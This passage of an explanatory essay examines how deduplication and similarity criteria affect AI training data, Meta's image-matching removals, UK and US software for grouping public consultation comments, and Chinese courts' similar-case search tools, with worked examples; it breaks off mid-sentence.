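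In tests on nine languages, deduplication generally improved models, but the benefit varied and had no clear link to how much text a language has online. This is somewhat reassuring for smaller languages, although only a few were tested. Text in many languages is very limited even before deduplication. In about 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half the documents came from sources related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

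In *Corpora deduplication or duplication in Natural Language Processing of few resourced languages?*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite of deduplication on Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico. They repeated a collection of 6.6 million words up to 30 times and trained simple word embeddings on it. With ten copies, the best method's agreement with native speakers' rankings of similar sentences rose from 0.459 to 0.495, where 1 is perfect agreement. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the test had only 30 reference sentences and the researchers used the same test to pick the best number of copies. The result also may not extend to large language models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rule developed for English suits a language with little text.

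There is less evidence about dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open training collections often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language. The study tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality as possible causes, but did not test deduplication.

### The Colombian police cartoon

On social media, a match can lead a platform to remove a person's speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's removals of posts and can overturn them, ruled on one such case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground with batons, along with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick").

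Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later because it matched a picture in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks. These banks store hashes of pictures that reviewers have already judged. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US advocacy group, understood the system to detect duplicates of known pictures rather than new violations. This bank was for criminal organisations, and a reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. It later admitted both decisions were wrong.

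The matching software had worked correctly, since the pictures were the same. The mistake was in the original judgement, and the software repeated it wherever the cartoon appeared. Users appealed against 215 removals and won 210 (98%). But Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, and then reversed the remaining removals. The total number of removals is not public, because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it.

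A good argument for such banks is that they treat everyone who posts the same picture alike and give reviewers far less to do, without raising the average number of mistakes. Suppose people post a harmless picture 10,000 times, and reviewers wrongly condemn it 1% of the time. If a different reviewer judges each post, users lose about 100 posts. If one reviewer's judgement applies to every copy, users have a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 10,000, so the average is the same. If two reviewers must agree to condemn the picture and their mistakes are independent, the average falls to one post.

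Meta required two reviewers to agree before a picture entered this kind of bank, but the cartoon got in anyway. Reviewers' mistakes may not be independent, because a satirical crest that misleads one of them can easily mislead another. A bank therefore needs a quick way to correct its entries. Repeated successful appeals make a bad entry easy to find. In this case they triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank.

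The Oversight Board recommended that Meta recheck entries that lead to many successful appeals, set time limits for removing wrong ones, and publish error rates for each content rule. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, gives the company's replies. Meta agreed in part to the rechecks and described a "circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement after a small number of successful appeals. On time limits, it promised to work towards standards for every bank, though not a single standard for all of them. It declined to publish the error rates, saying that figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context.

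Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the cartoon was a rare accident. In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would scan only for severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes", but the company gave no data on error rates, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Scanning for fewer things should reduce wrongful removals, but it does not correct a wrong entry in a bank that remains in use.

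### When the same picture is a different case

The cartoon broke no rule, so all the posts should have stayed up, whatever their authors meant. Other pictures are acceptable in some posts but not in others. Meta's rule on dangerous organisations forbids praising or substantively supporting such groups, so a gang's emblem breaks the rule in a recruitment post but may not in a critical news report. A program that compares only the pictures will treat the two posts alike.

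Under the Oversight Board's charter, Meta must consider after a decision whether it can apply the result to "identical content with parallel context", so a matching picture is not enough by itself. Automatic removal makes sense for images of child sexual abuse, because hardly any context could make posting them acceptable. Meta can also set a bank to add a warning or guide a human reviewer instead of deleting the post. It could reserve automatic deletion for pictures that are forbidden in every context and have people check the rest, but this would require more reviewers and slow down removal.

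Context matters in training data too. LAION-440M contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. A model needs very few of them to learn to recognise the flag, but their captions may concern trade, migration or football, and SemDeDup deletes the captions along with the pictures.

Deleting copies also discards the number of copies there were. Penedo and colleagues recorded this number for each document before removing the copies, and found that documents with no copies or a great many tended to be of lower quality than those in between. They then repeated the better documents up to ten times, which generally improved the models. For other purposes, the count may be the most important information, as when thousands of people send a government the same letter.

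## Grouping and deduplicating public comments

Governments often ask the public to comment on proposals, and officials may receive tens of thousands of replies. Many officials now use software to sort the replies into themes or find copies of the same letter. Either way, somebody has to decide when two people have said the same thing. UK officials have published detailed evaluations of tools that group replies by theme, while the debate in the United States has mostly been about copied letters.

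### How Consult produces themes

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, describes the tool's steps.

A language model first adds background to the consultation question and labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then reads the responses in batches sorted by label and lists the topics in each batch. Because the lists overlap, the model then removes duplicate topics and combines similar ones into a much shorter list, a step called topic condensation.

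When a model merges topics from different batches of comments, it can turn two views into one theme. Suppose a government proposes licences for cosmetic clinics. One batch produces the topic "treatments will cost customers more", and another produces "licence fees will close small clinics". The model might keep both topics or combine them as "cost".

The next step, topic refinement, removes evaluative language to make the themes neutral. "Licences will make treatment safer" and "licences will not make treatment safer" might both become "effect on safety". The label for agreement preserves some of the difference, but it applies to the whole response. Someone who supports licences for other reasons but doubts that they improve safety would be recorded as agreeing with the proposal and mentioning safety.

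Officials then review the list. In a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, policy staff compared the short list with a longer one from before the final condensation, and could merge, split, add or rename themes (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). For example, they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" (traits such as age, race and disability) into one theme for each. They knew which decisions the analysis had to inform, so they could judge which differences mattered. They found the work demanding, and it did not get easier in later rounds.

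Finally, the model maps each response to any approved themes that fit, which may be several or none. Reviewers can check and change the result.

### The F1 score

Evaluators measure how well the mapping agrees with a reviewer's by using the multi-label F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool also chose:

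F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer picks themes A and B for a response, and the tool picks A and C. One of the tool's two themes is right, so precision is 0.5. The tool found one of the reviewer's two themes, so recall is also 0.5, and F1 is 0.5. Evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the results.

F1 treats every wrong theme as equally wrong. If B is "cost to customers" and C is "cost to clinics", the tool has made a smaller mistake than if C is "staff training", but F1 is 0.5 either way. If officials had merged B and C into "cost", the tool and the reviewer would have chosen the same two themes and F1 would be 1, although neither would have read the response differently.

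### How well Consult agrees with reviewers

Evaluators have tested Consult on several live exercises. The Scottish consultation had about 2,000 responses, and the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry received over 50,000. Consult sorted the Commission's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, as well as a separate set of responses that people sent through a campaign website.

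| Responses | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits campaign, first review | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits campaign, second review | 0.86 | Not measured |

Reviewers often agreed with Consult more than with each other. But in the Scottish and disability benefits evaluations, reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which alone can produce this result. Suppose Consult picks A and B. One reviewer keeps both and adds C, while another keeps both and adds D. Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.8 with Consult, but their F1 with each other is 0.67.

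Consult's F1 score on the campaign responses rose from about 0.44 in the first review to 0.86 in the second, which shows how unstable the scores can be. Between the two reviews of the main consultation, experts gave further feedback on the themes. If the same happened with the campaign responses, better themes may explain much of the rise. The second group of reviewers may also have been more willing to leave Consult's answers unchanged.

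The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of water reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to agree, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison. If the agreements were independent, a third person who agreed with each group 55% of the time would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time.

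A blind test avoids the problem of reviewers starting from the tool's answer. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute. F1 was 0.75 when people mapped the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when reviewers corrected the tool's answers. The tests used different consultations, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of seeing the answers. Still, the lowest score for any question in the second test (0.91) was above the highest in the blind test (0.90).

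None of this makes the tools worse than people, who also often disagree. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. The AI matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers, who agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more than exact agreement, and that differences between Consult and the reviewers barely affected the ranking. But on one question, Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277, while the reviewers found A in 250 and B in 329. Each theme moved only one place, but a minister who asked for the most common theme would have received a different answer depending on whose counts were used.

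### What the scores leave out

Readers cannot tell from the mapping scores whether officials chose the right themes, because Consult and the reviewers pick from the same list. If the list had only one theme and it applied to every response, they would agree perfectly without learning anything about the responses. Merging themes can also change their ranking. Suppose 300 people mention safety, 200 mention costs to customers and another 150 mention costs to clinics. Safety is the most common theme, but merging the two cost themes puts cost first, with 350 responses.

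The Scottish evaluation has some evidence that views disappeared as the list of themes became shorter. Reviewers added the label "Other" 793 times, to 14% of responses, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of these labels were mistakes, or marked a response as negative. But when reviewers went back to the responses, they often found that the longer list had covered them. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more.

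In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and people who did not (4.39%), which suggests that the list did not leave out one group's views more than the other's. But the label doesn't help identify themes that are too broad, because a reviewer who reads a response saying that fees will close small clinics has no reason to choose "None of the above" if the list includes "cost".

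The Department for Transport compared the themes its tool found with those people had found. Without seeing the human themes, the tool identified 124 of the 165 (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% for individual questions. About half of the tool's themes matched none of the human ones. Some of these may be real themes that people missed or thought unimportant, and the model may have invented others.

To produce these figures, the department used another language model to decide when two themes were "the same". That model achieved an F1 score of 0.8 against human judgements. The evaluation of a grouping therefore depends on a second, imperfect criterion of likeness.

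Deciding how detailed the themes should be also takes judgement. Some of the department's older consultations had themes as general as "Benefits (general)", whereas the new tool listed particular benefits. Some reviewers were unsure whether to have one theme for accessible travel or a separate theme for each mode of transport. A department deciding whether to go ahead with a scheme may need only general themes, while one deciding which stations to rebuild needs more specific ones.

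Two features of the department's tool reduce the risk of losing a view. It reports rare themes separately as "golden insights", so that a relevant point doesn't disappear because few people made it, and it gives users a written reason for each merger. Officials also read a random sample of responses before approving the list of themes. In live use, 90% of the final main themes had been in the first version of the tool's list, though, as with the mapping, officials had seen that list before deciding.

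### Copies in US rulemaking

US federal agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and consider them before deciding. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received nearly 22 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Pew Research Center found that only about 6% of them, or around 1.3 million, were unique. Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews federal rules, wrote in November 2024 that one agency had used deduplication software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

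Kopp's *Clustering Federal Register Comments for Efficient, Manual Review* describes using software to group 20,255 comments on how the government should record race and ethnicity. 82 texts, each sent at least six times, made up 68% of the comments. The program also found near-copies by turning every comment into an embedding and clustering the embeddings. That left 4,289 comments that were neither exact copies nor in a cluster.

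Of the 43 clusters, 24 came from letter-writing campaigns for a Middle Eastern and North African category. Together they contained 13,923 comments. The program kept the 24 separate because their wording differed, but a tool that groups by theme could have combined them. The reviewers received the full text of every comment along with its cluster, so they could still disagree with the grouping.

The public may see far fewer comments than an agency receives. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For a recent rule on which waters federal law protects, the EPA received 121,798 comments and had posted 2,095, including 47 letters that each represented a campaign.

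When an agency posts one letter to represent thousands, readers rely on the published count to know how many people wrote. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the count on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, because the form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one count from 310 to over a million. News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government has removed the question from the form but has not corrected the old counts.

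Agencies are also turning to newer AI. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, October 2025) reported that the EPA might use AI to help read and respond to comments. At a July 2026 panel, the law professor Cary Coglianese said that software now sorts comments quickly and rather effectively, a job that contractors once did with photocopies and scissors (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Government Executive).

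Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer on the panel, feared that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He was describing a possibility, but government staff had already used ChatGPT to decide which humanities grants concerned diversity. A program that can find every comment on a subject makes it easy to read those comments carefully or to ignore them all. If an agency cannot explain how it sorted the comments, a court may also doubt that it properly considered them.

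### Arguments or votes

People who see little value in copies say that agencies weigh arguments in rulemaking rather than count votes. Regulations.gov tells commenters the same thing. If a rule would cause flooding, the agency should deal with the problem whether one person or 10,000 people point it out. Totals also depend on how well campaigns organise, and some of the names may be false. The Department for Transport tells its staff that people who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, and it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

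The other side holds that numbers and personal circumstances carry information. Suppose an agency plans to replace paper forms with a website, and 4,000 people each write, "I have no internet at home." Each letter is evidence about a different household. If the letters are genuine, at least 4,000 people would have difficulty, though the agency still wouldn't know what share of the public they represent. But 4,000 copies of "this rule is unlawful" are no better evidence about the law than one.

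Repeating an argument doesn't make it sounder, but repeated reports of a problem can show how many people it affects. Deduplication software cannot settle whether officials should also give weight to how many people want something, because that is a question about democracy. In practice, numbers influence officials even where nobody counts votes. Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations".

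### When paraphrases count as copies

The rule for what counts as a copy affects both the number of comments and their content. Here are five invented comments on the plan to end paper forms:

1. "Keep the paper forms. Many people have no internet."
2. The same text from another person.
3. The same text, plus "I am blind and my screen reader cannot open your website."
4. "Please don't abolish paper. Plenty of us aren't online."
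5. "Scrap the paper forms. Hardly anyone lacks internet now."

Suppose an official reads one comment from each group, starting with the lowest number.

| Two comments count as the same if they have | Groups | What the official misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1 and 2; 3; 4; 5 | A second person sent the first text |
| The same template, ignoring additions | 1, 2 and 3; 4; 5 | The website doesn't work for a blind user |
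| The same main point | 1, 2, 3 and 4; 5 | Also, someone made the point in their own words |
| The same neutral theme ("internet access") | All five | Also, people disagree |

With a count for each group, the official would know how many people commented but still would not know about the screen reader, which may be the most useful fact in all five comments.

Agencies have good reason to look beyond identical text, because a campaign can now use a language model to write a different letter for every supporter. If an agency removes only exact copies, 10,000 such letters count as 10,000 distinct comments, while 10,000 people who signed a form letter count as one. Treating paraphrases as copies removes that advantage. But it also groups people who reached the same view independently, and the text alone may not show whether anyone organised them.

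Some campaigns already plan for deduplication. Earthworks' *H.R. 2347 Could Shift Power From Communities to Corporations*, a page for sending letters to Congress, asks supporters to add a sentence or two because offices may group identical messages. If the software ignores additions, officials never see the personal facts that supporters add. A better design would record the number of copies and show officials only what each person added. If a tenth of 300,000 people added a sentence, officials would have 30,000 sentences to read instead of 300,000 letters.

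### What DSIT discloses about Consult

DSIT's transparency record is unusually detailed. It names the model then in use (GPT-4o), describes every step and reports the early comparison with policy advisers, including the result that favoured the advisers. DSIT also acknowledges that the model may be biased, that its reasoning is opaque, and that there are legal concerns about whether officials will have properly read and considered every response. The code is open source.

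However, the record has no rule for when two topics are similar enough to combine. A programmer can look for the instructions in the code, but the model still has to interpret a word such as "similar" in each case. The record also doesn't list which topics the model combined in a given consultation. DSIT is far more open than Telangana, which withheld the code and threshold of its welfare software, but a respondent still cannot find out whether Consult merged their concern with a different one.

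Respondents may have reason to object to condensation because it affects which views officials see as separate, even though officials make the policy decisions and can edit the tool's output. DSIT explains that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. Publishing the topics before and after condensation for each consultation would let people check its effects. This should take little extra work, since the Scottish officials already received both lists.

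### The House bill on mass comments

In July 2026 Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people. Agencies would have to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment, and label mass comments. They could post a single example of a mass comment, or one of its variations, but would have to show how many similar ones they had received.

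James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, then proposed a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It keeps the human check and the labels but drops the permission to post one example and the duty to show the number. Each agency would instead set its own policy on posting and considering mass comments, following guidance from the White House budget office. An agency that still posted one letter for thousands would have to label it but would not have to publish the count.

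Neither version defines when two comments are "substantively identical", so the budget office or the agencies would have to choose the criterion. The budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, including on software that identifies mass comments. The requirement that the submission be organised should protect people who happen to agree, but software that compares only texts cannot tell whether a submission was organised. Both versions also state that they don't affect how agencies consider mass comments, so they don't settle whether comments should be treated as arguments or votes.

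In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that many repeated comments had come from false profiles, and that the bill had been changed to address the Democrats' concerns. The committee approved an amended version on 22 July, but the vote still split by party, with 24 Republicans in favour and 19 Democrats against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists that vote as the latest action. An earlier version passed the House in May 2024 but not the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). If both chambers don't pass the current bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

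## Finding similar cases for judges in China

China's Supreme People's Court has written down what makes two court cases similar, whereas the US bill on mass comments does not define when two comments are the same. Since 31 July 2020, the court's guiding opinions have required judges to search for similar earlier cases in some matters. Chinese law rests mainly on statutes, and earlier judgments generally do not bind later courts, so two judges can apply the same statute differently. Supreme People's Court Monitor's blog post *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) calls inconsistent decisions an ongoing issue in the Chinese courts. The stated aim of the search, which Supreme People's Court Monitor quotes elsewhere, is to "unify the application of laws and enhance judicial credibility".

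According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), an earlier case is similar if its basic facts, its main points of dispute or its questions about applying the law resemble those of the pending case. The definition gives no weights to these three kinds of resemblance, so the judge must decide which counts.

### When judges must search

Judges must search for similar cases if they propose to send a case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee. They must also search if the principles for deciding the case are unclear or not yet uniform, if a court president or division head asks for a search, or in "other relevant circumstances". The judge in charge does the search and is responsible for its accuracy.

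Judges search four groups of decisions in order:

1. guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes for all courts
2. other model cases and judgments from the Supreme People's Court
3. reference cases and judgments from the province's high court
4. judgments from the next higher court and the judge's own court.

A judge who finds a similar case in one group can stop searching. The judge can therefore stop at a loosely similar guiding case without seeing a nearly identical case from their own court. Outside the first group, judges should prefer cases from the past three years.

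A court should follow a similar guiding case unless it conflicts with a later law or judicial interpretation. If a party or prosecutor cites one, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. Judges may depart from similar cases that are not guiding cases, and if a party cites one, they need only explain their view. Han (2024), in *法官回应类案的程序与方法*, notes that parties cite these cases most often, so the weaker duty applies to most citations.

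### The national case database

In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened a national database with 3,711 edited cases, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*. The Supreme People's Court (2026) told the national legislature that the database had more than 5,300 cases by March 2026.

The database's rules, partly translated in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, go further than the 2020 opinions. Courts at all levels must search the database when they hear a case. They may draw on a similar case in their reasoning but may not use it as the legal basis of the judgment. If a party cites a case from the database, the court must respond in the judgment itself.

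Editors make much of the choice about which cases count as alike before anyone searches, when they select cases for the People's Court Case Database. The rules generally allow no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal question. Chinese courts concluded 151,200 theft cases at first instance in 2025 alone, so the editors leave out nearly all of them. *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) describes how judges at the Supreme People's Court review each proposed case for its application of law, its reasoning and its values.

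Finder also asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges about the database. They found it helpful, but several said it had too few cases in any one area to compare. One complained that the summaries left out too many facts, and a search program cannot compare facts that are missing from the summaries.

### From a written rule to a score

The oldest kind of search software compares words. BM25, a standard formula, scores an earlier case higher the more words it shares with the description of the new case, and rare words count for more. Newer programs compare embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, so "stole" can match "took without permission".

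Other methods try to compare the law. Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, score two cases by the articles of criminal law that both judgments cite. Each shared article adds

log(number of cases in the collection / number of cases that cite the article)

With base-10 logarithms and a collection of 4.3 million cases, an article cited in 430,000 cases adds 1, and one cited in 4,300 adds 3. Rare articles therefore count for more, but a rare article is not necessarily more important. If courts cite the article on voluntary surrender very often, a match on it will add little, even in a case where surrender decides the sentence. A pending case has no judgment yet, so somebody must first say which articles apply.

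*JUREX-4E* (2025) compares cases using legal experts' notes on the four elements of a crime in Chinese legal theory: the interest harmed, the act, the offender and the offender's state of mind. The notes make the comparison closer to one a lawyer would make.

Language models can rewrite the query, reorder the results and explain why a case is similar. However, *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) points out that a persuasive explanation does not establish that the two cases are alike.

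### How legal experts labelled relevance

LeCaRDv2 is a public test for software that finds similar cases. It has 800 queries, each the facts section of a real criminal case, and 55,192 cases to search. Nobody could read every pair of query and case, so several search programs first picked 30 candidates for each query. Li and colleagues recruited 41 experts in criminal law, and three of them judged each candidate against its query.

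The experts graded overall relevance on four levels, following the Supreme People's Court's guidance. They also gave separate grades for the nature of the crime, the penalty and any dispute about procedure. No formula linked these grades to the overall one, so each expert decided how much each aspect mattered.

The separate scales already contain value judgements. For the nature of the crime, two cases get a 3 if they share the legal elements but not the circumstances, and a 2 if they share the circumstances but not the legal elements. For the penalty, they get a 3 if the offenders committed the crimes in similar ways but differ in personal circumstances, such as age, previous convictions or whether they surrendered. They get a 2 if only the personal circumstances are similar.

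The experts' agreement on overall relevance had a kappa of 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, this kappa means they agreed about 71% of the time. That leaves a good deal of disagreement among people with the same training and instructions, though Li and colleagues take the kappa as a sign of high quality. The final score is the average of the three grades, which hides the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 4, grades of 4, 4 and 1 have the same average as three grades of 3.

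In a test on 160 queries, BM25 placed 60.5% of the relevant cases among its first 100 results. The best embedding model placed 42.1% there, even after training on the experts' labels. Among the first 1,000 results, the embedding model found 82% of the relevant cases and BM25 found 70%. The average query had about 21 relevant cases, so a judge using BM25 would have to look through 100 results to find roughly 13 of them. BM25 had an advantage in this test because it had helped pick the candidates that the experts labelled.

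These scores date from 2023 and are weak evidence of what current language models can do. Later results are hard to compare because some researchers search all 55,000 or so cases, while others search a subset of 1,390, which is much easier.

### Two thefts

In this invented example, the choice of method changes the result. Case A is pending, and the court has already decided cases B and C.

- A: "Defendant took phone from café table, later surrendered."
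- B: "Defendant took phone from café table, later arrested."
- C: "Woman stole bicycle outside station but reported herself to police."

Suppose the phones and the bicycle are worth the same and nobody has a previous conviction.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Different words used in the two summaries | 9 | 18 |
| Words in common | 7 | 0 |
| Crime | Both theft | Both theft |
| Offender surrendered | Only in A | In both |

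A program that compares words will pick B, because its overlap is 7/9 (about 0.78) and C's is 0. But C is the better comparison for deciding how severe the sentence should be, because surrender is one of the circumstances that affect sentencing. Comparing only the legal elements of theft does not help choose between B and C, since all three cases have them.

A designer could add w to the score whenever both offenders surrendered, which would put C first if w is above 0.78. But that setting would be wrong if A's lawyer argued instead that the phone was lost property and that taking it was not theft. B would then be the useful case, and the surrender would be irrelevant. A good search therefore has to start from the point in dispute, which the judge or the parties must identify.

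Expert labels do not remove the problem. Suppose experts regard taking a phone from a table as unlike stealing a bicycle in the street, and surrendering as unlike being arrested. On LeCaRDv2's penalty scale, the pair A and B then gets a 3, and the pair A and C gets a 2. A program that reproduced these labels perfectly would still rank B first.

### AI tools in the courts

Some Chinese courts have built case search into the software judges use every day. In *从经验理性到数字理性*, Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), who all work at a Shanghai court, discuss a platform that automatically shows judges similar cases. They report problems with its data, its algorithms and the way judges cite the results, and recommend adding warnings for judgments that deviate from similar cases. *类案检索技术研究综述* (Xie, Yin and Qiao, 2024) found that most Chinese case search platforms were at an early stage and lacked stable, interpretable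 algorithms.

Courts in Shenzhen use a language model for more of the work. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reports that their system has assisted with more than 600,000 cases since June 2024. It summarises the facts, identifies the points in dispute, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasoning of the judgment. The judge reaches a preliminary decision first and edits the draft afterwards. Baixing Guanzhu's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported that 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing the system's functions by September 2026, and that a national rollout was planned.

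The developers trained the model on published judgments and cases from the national database. Earlier cases can therefore influence a draft without appearing in search results, where a judge could read them and reject them as different.

Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system, told Yicai that it rarely invents legal material. Liu's reasons were that it looks up statutes and that the reasoning in Chinese judgments cannot mention earlier cases. The claim about earlier cases is too strong, since a court must respond in its judgment when a party cites a case from the national database.

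The Supreme People's Court insists that AI may only assist and that only judges can bear responsibility for a judgment. Its president, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### Consistency and legal judgement

The best argument for these tools is that judges cannot follow cases they don't know about. Two judges hearing similar theft cases may choose different sentences only because they remember different past cases. A shared database gives both judges the same starting point, and a defendant's lawyer can search it for a case that the judge missed.

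Courts are moving to a single national platform, partly to make judgments in similar cases more uniform. The Supreme People's Court reports that regions that had used it for more than six months had lower rates of appeals and requests for retrial than the national average. This is some evidence of a benefit, but these regions may have had lower rates before, and the platform changed many other things, such as how people file cases. Appeal rates also do not measure whether similar defendants receive similar sentences.

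Critics can reply that software may make judges more consistent by giving them all the same wrong comparison. Suppose thieves who surrender usually get four months and others get six. A program that matches cases by wording might compare a thief who surrendered mostly with thieves who didn't, and report six months as normal. If the program also warned judges about sentences that deviate from the norm, a judge who correctly gave four months would have to justify it. If judges gave six months instead, their sentences would vary less, but thieves who surrendered would serve two months too long.

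The rules do not require judges to follow the similar cases that a search finds. Zhu and Hong (2024), in *长三角区域司法案件类案检索机制的实践路径*, argue that judges have a duty to search but not to adopt the result, and warn that strict requirements could make searches a formality. Sun (2024), in *司法类案运用的困境及突破*, adds that a judge must first establish that two cases are alike in substance, and that courts should accept some variety in judgments. However, courts count the use of database cases when they evaluate the quality of judges' work, which gives judges a reason to follow a match even when they have doubts.

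Liu has a different worry, which he calls an "echo of bias". Because the Shenzhen system writes arguments for a decision the judge has already made, it may strengthen a mistake that the judge would have noticed while writing alone. He says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this.

Evidence about how judges use the tools is mostly anecdotal. In 2024, Liu interviewed around 20 judges and developers in Shenzhen about a drafting tool. Many judges resisted it at first, but most came to use it often. Those who handled small loan disputes saw little need for it, and judges disagreed about whether it helped with complex cases. Interviews about a drafting tool cannot show how often judges reject a similar case because an important fact differs.

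Courts must respond when a party cites a guiding case, but in most published judgments from 2019 to 2021 where a party did so, the court did not respond. Judges who mention searching for similar cases rarely identify the ones they found, and they usually keep the analysis in an internal file that the parties cannot see. If courts disclosed these cases and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, a defendant like A could point out that the program had overlooked the surrender.

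## A general-purpose assistant asked to group or merge items

Chinese judges search for similar cases under a written definition of similarity. People who ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to sort a list often give no definition at all. Suppose a housing officer types "group these complaints and remove the duplicates" and pastes in five invented complaints from tenants:

1. "The boiler broke and my baby got ill. Please repair it."
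2. "The boiler broke and I lost a day's pay waiting for the engineer. I want compensation."
3. "The roof leaks and the damp has set off my asthma. Please move me to another flat."
4. "The roof leaks and has ruined my sofa. Please repair it."
5. "The lift broke and I lost a day's pay because I can't use the stairs. Please move me to another flat."

The assistant could reasonably group these complaints by cause, by harm or by the remedy the tenant wants. The table shows what happens if it then keeps the first one in each group and deletes the rest as duplicates.

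| Grouped by | Groups | Deleted | What the officer no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 and 2 (boiler); 3 and 4 (roof); 5 (lift) | 2 and 4 | The ruined sofa and the only request for compensation |
| Harm | 1 and 3 (illness); 2 and 5 (lost pay); 4 (sofa) | 3 and 5 | The broken lift and both requests to move |
| Remedy | 1 and 4 (repair); 2 (compensation); 3 and 5 (move) | 4 and 5 | The broken lift and the ruined sofa |

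Each grouping would be useful to someone. A repairs team needs the complaints grouped by cause, while whoever manages the compensation budget needs them grouped by remedy. No two complaints match on more than one of the three, so an assistant that required two matches would delete nothing.

### Where the unstated criterion comes from

The criterion for grouping comes partly from the prompt. If the officer had written "for the repairs team", the assistant would have good reason to group by cause. Where the prompt gives no hint, the criterion comes from the model's training, as in emergency triage, so the officer can't look it up.

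An assistant given thousands of complaints may write a program that compares their embeddings. The embedding model then largely determines which differences count, and the officer may not know which model the program used.

The order of the items also affects which ones the assistant keeps. In the list above, it keeps complaint 1 under all three criteria because that complaint comes first. If the officer had pasted the list in reverse, the assistant would have deleted the complaint about the sick baby under all three.

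### Similarity in a stated respect

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, studied the same problem with pairs of sentences. Researchers had long asked people to rate how similar two sentences were without saying in what respect. Deshpande and colleagues describe such a rating as a weighted average:

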